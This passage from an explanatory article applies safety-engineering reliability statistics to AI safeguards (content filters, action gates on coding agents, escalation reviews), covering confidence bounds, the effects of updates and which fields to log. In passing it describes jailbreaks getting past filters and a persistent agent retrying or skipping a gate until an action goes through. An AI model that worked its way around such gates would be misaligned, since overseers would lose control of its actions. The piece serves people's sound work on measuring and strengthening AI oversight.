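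The log also has to separate misses from false alarms. The invented filter made 4,803 errors in 10 million requests: 4,800 false alarms and three known leaks. If leaks rose tenfold to 30, the total would rise only to 4,830, and the overall error rate would barely change.

Salako and Muhammad found that this loss of detail can undermine even a deliberately cautious analysis. They calculated how many correct decisions a classifier would need to make after one failure before an assessor could again be 95% confident in it. In one example, an assessor who recorded the type of failure needed to see about 10¹³. An assessor who knew only that something had failed needed about a thousandth as many, and so would trust the classifier far too soon. The numbers are extreme because the example uses very strict targets for cars, but the risk of trusting a classifier too soon matters for any log that records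 only "correct" and "incorrect".

For hourly rates, the recorded times must also be complete. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) requires records of all failures and all time in use, including when a unit goes out of service. An AI company would also need to record the start and end of each outage. Otherwise it would count hours when the filter was off as hours of protection.

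An account or task number is useful because attempts come in groups. If the 200 hazardous blocks came from 20 people who each sent nearly the same request ten times, the log contains closer to 20 independent tests of the filter than 200.

### What a record without failures can show

When a safeguard has no known failures, the record still sets an upper limit on how often it fails. For n independent hazardous demands, the 95% limit is the miss probability p at which the chance of stopping them all, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 5%:

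p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For failures over time, the corresponding limit is about 3/T per hour after T hours without a failure.

| Record without a failure | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 hazardous demands | Miss probability of 53% |
| 29 hazardous demands | Miss probability of 10% |
| 299 hazardous demands | Miss probability of 1% |
| 720 hours (one month) | 4.2 × 10⁻³ failures per hour |
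| 300,000 hours (34 years) | 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, the weak end of SIL 1 |

Ladkin and Littlewood round the demand figures to 30 and 300 and calculate that 99% confidence would take about half as much evidence again.

A company that has handled four escalations correctly can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that its review misses half of all dangerous cases. Showing a miss rate below 10% at that confidence takes 29 cases without a miss, and showing one below 1% takes 299. With one real case a quarter, the company would need more than seven years to reach 29 and about 75 years to reach 299. Monthly drills would reach 29 in under two and a half years, but they would show only that the review handles cases like those in the drills.

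Test cases can replace much of the waiting needed to support an hourly claim. At 0.28 hazardous demands an hour, the invented filter would meet the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour if it missed no more than about one hazardous demand in 28,000. To show this at 95% confidence, the filter would have to block about 85,000 independent test cases without a miss. Writing that many cases would be a large task, but running them would take far less than 34 years. The claim would then depend on how closely the test cases match real users' requests.

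*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that a record may also be clean because all the inputs were easy, or because a mistake in generating the tests left out every input on which the system fails. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of software that stops performing its safety function when a particular combination of inputs switches on a hidden maintenance mode. Records from normal use wouldn't contain that combination, so they couldn't be used to predict what would happen if it occurred in a new setting. A filter has much the same problem when someone discovers a jailbreak that was absent from last year's traffic.

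### Too few dangerous cases in real traffic

OpenAI had this problem when it evaluated Auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues write that the company's internal traffic "undersamples the long tail of possibly dangerous scenarios", so they measured safety on synthetic cases.

In the illustrative snapshot, the gate denied seven of 10,000 actions. Even if all seven were hazardous, the company would need about 430,000 actions to collect 299 hazardous demands. If only 4% of denials were justified, as in the invented filter log, it would need more than ten million actions.

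In production, OpenAI monitors how often Codex asks to leave the sandbox, how often the gate approves or rejects these requests, how much delay the gate adds, when users override it and which commands it often flags. These records help spot a gate that has become too strict or has stopped denying anything. They don't count dangerous actions that the gate approved, for which OpenAI relies on synthetic tests and red-teaming by people and AI models.

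Synthetic cases give enough demands to measure a miss probability, but the company chooses the mix of hazards in them. Real traffic has the right mix, though it contains too few hazardous demands to measure that probability well. The company can combine the two sources by weighting the miss rate for each kind of hazard by how common that kind is in real traffic. The estimate is weakest for hazards that have not yet appeared in traffic and that nobody has thought to test.

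### After an update

AI companies often change their safeguards, and each change affects whether earlier data still counts as evidence. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), testing supports a reliability claim only if it uses the version of the software that the claim covers. Schäbe and Braband write that a component usually counts as a different one after a bug fix. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the period between significant updates, which they say include further training and a change of threshold.

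For an hourly claim, each update to the filter restarts the count of operating hours. If a company updates its filter every month, no version runs for more than about 720 hours. A month without a leak would then support an upper limit no lower than 4.2 × 10⁻³ leaks per hour, so the company could never show SIL 1 per hour by counting only the current version's hours.

Recorded hazardous demands are easier to reuse, because the company can replay them on the new version within hours. If the new filter blocked all 203 demands, and they were a fair, independent sample, the company could be 95% confident that the filter's miss probability is below about 1.5%.

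But they aren't a fair sample, because the old filter selected nearly all of them. Suppose there were really 30 leaks, and the company knows about three of them. The new version catches 25 of the 30, including the three known ones, but misses 15 of the 200 requests that the old version blocked.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Missed among all 230 hazardous demands | 30 (13%) | 20 (8.7%) |
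| Missed among the 203 recorded ones | 3 (1.5%) | 15 (7.4%) |

The new filter is better but looks five times worse in the replay. The company could reduce this bias by adding both leaks from random audits and attacks that its testers developed without using either version. It should also leave out any request that the developers used to train the new version, because a request no longer tests a filter that has learned the answer to it.

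Replays also leave out how users and agents would react to the new safeguard. A user whose request the new filter blocks may rephrase it, and the log can't contain that second attempt. Likewise, once a new action gate decides differently from the old one, the agent's later recorded actions no longer show what it would have done. A replay can test each recorded decision separately, but it can't measure the chance that a persistent agent eventually gets through.

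After retraining or replacing a safeguard, a company may still be able to use some of the old version's record. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) studies how the failure history of an existing system can support claims about a replacement that its developers believe to be better. Engineers have long argued this way, mostly about hardware. The argument needs evidence that the change made nothing important worse, which is hard to establish for a retrained classifier because retraining may close one gap and open another.

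Software's past record can stop being good evidence of its reliability when its surroundings change, even if the software stays the same. Schäbe and Braband describe the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, which failed because of control software taken from Ariane 4. The software had worked on the older rocket, but Ariane 5 had much greater horizontal acceleration, which produced a value the software couldn't handle. Similarly, a filter's record with one AI model may not apply to a more capable model behind the same filter, because answers that used to be harmless may now be useful to an attacker.

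### Adding up hours on identical copies

A large service runs many copies of the same filter, so its operator might add up their hours. If the invented filter runs on 1,000 servers, a month contains 720,000 server-hours. Three leaks in that time give a rate of 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is inside the SIL 1 band. The public is no safer, because there are still three leaks a month. Dividing by server-hours makes the filter look safer than it is, for the same reason that dividing by requests does.

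Pooled hours are useful for faults that occur separately in each copy. If one server's filter sometimes crashes without affecting the others, 720,000 server-hours are a good basis for estimating the crash rate. Process plants pool valve-failure records this way. But a bad update may break every copy at once, so 1,000 servers provide little more evidence about it than one server would.

Pooling hours across copies of an agent doesn't lower the limit on harmful events for a whole company, even when the copies are independent. Suppose 500 developers each run a coding agent behind a gate for 160 hours a month, with no known harm. The 80,000 agent-hours support a limit of about 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ harmful events per agent-hour. But the company runs 500 agents at once, so its limit is 500 times higher, or one harmful event every 53 working hours. Dividing 3 by 160 gives the same limit without counting the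 agents.

Identical copies of a safeguard normally give the same verdict on the same request, so the evidence logs provide about wrong judgements depends on how many different hazardous demands the copies face between them. The *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* suggests running many copies of a program in parallel to speed up testing, and specifies that they should use different data sets.

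The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, shows how much the choice of unit can matter. Schäbe and Braband assume about 50,000 treatments across all 11 machines before the first incident. They count these as 50,000 failure-free operating hours, far short of the 300,000 needed for SIL 1. But if each treatment counted as a demand, 50,000 without a failure would support an upper limit of 6 × 10⁻⁵ on the probability of failure per demand, which is in the SIL 4 band.

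Few of those treatments tested the faulty part of the software. One fault appeared only when an operator entered an unusual series of keystrokes within eight seconds, and operators needed practice before they could type that fast. The early record therefore contained few hazardous demands, and the demand rate rose as operators became more skilled. People who use an AI model also learn, so an early record may understate how often they will later find its weak points.

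Dependence between demands can make a longer failure-free record less convincing. Salako and Muhammad modelled an assessor who has some doubt that a classifier's results are independent. As correct results accumulated, the worst-case confidence in the classifier rose, then fell towards zero. A very long run of successes could mean that the classifier is good, or that one kind of easy condition happened to persist. Tests under different conditions can distinguish between these explanations in a way that more records of the same kind can't.

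### Fields to log for each safeguard

A log can be used for more than one measure only if it contains enough detail to count the demands again later. Keeping full requests makes this possible but means storing sensitive conversations, so a company may keep complete records only for blocked requests and a random sample of allowed ones.

For an escalation review, the time since the last successful response also matters. Jin and colleagues recommend setting a maximum time between uses of a safety function and running a test whenever that limit is reached. A company could likewise run a drill whenever its escalation review has gone unused for a set time. Jin and colleagues also recommend comparing the recorded demand rate and failure probability with the design figures, for instance once a year.

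| | Filter | Action gate | Escalation review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fields to log** | Filter and model versions, route, request and answer, decision, account, type of harm, outage times | Gate and agent versions, tools, proposed action and context, verdict, later attempts at the same result, actions that skipped the gate, running hours | Time of alarm, time opened, decision, action taken, later outcome, drills and their results |
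| **What a per-demand measure can support** | Share of known hazardous demands missed, for each type of harm | Share of known hazardous episodes in which an attempt succeeded | Share of drills failed, and a rough limit from the few real cases |
| **What a per-hour measure can support** | Known leaks per hour at the current demand rate, and frequency of outages | Known harmful events per running hour, for the current agent and tasks | Frequency of breakdowns, if drills or alarms reveal them; too few real cases for a useful harm rate |
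| **What needs tests or audits** | Unknown leaks: random audits of allowed traffic, planted requests and red-teaming | Harm among allowed or unchecked actions: random audits; rare dangers: synthetic cases | Wrong judgements: realistic cases sent without warning; missed alarms: searches of conversations that raised none |
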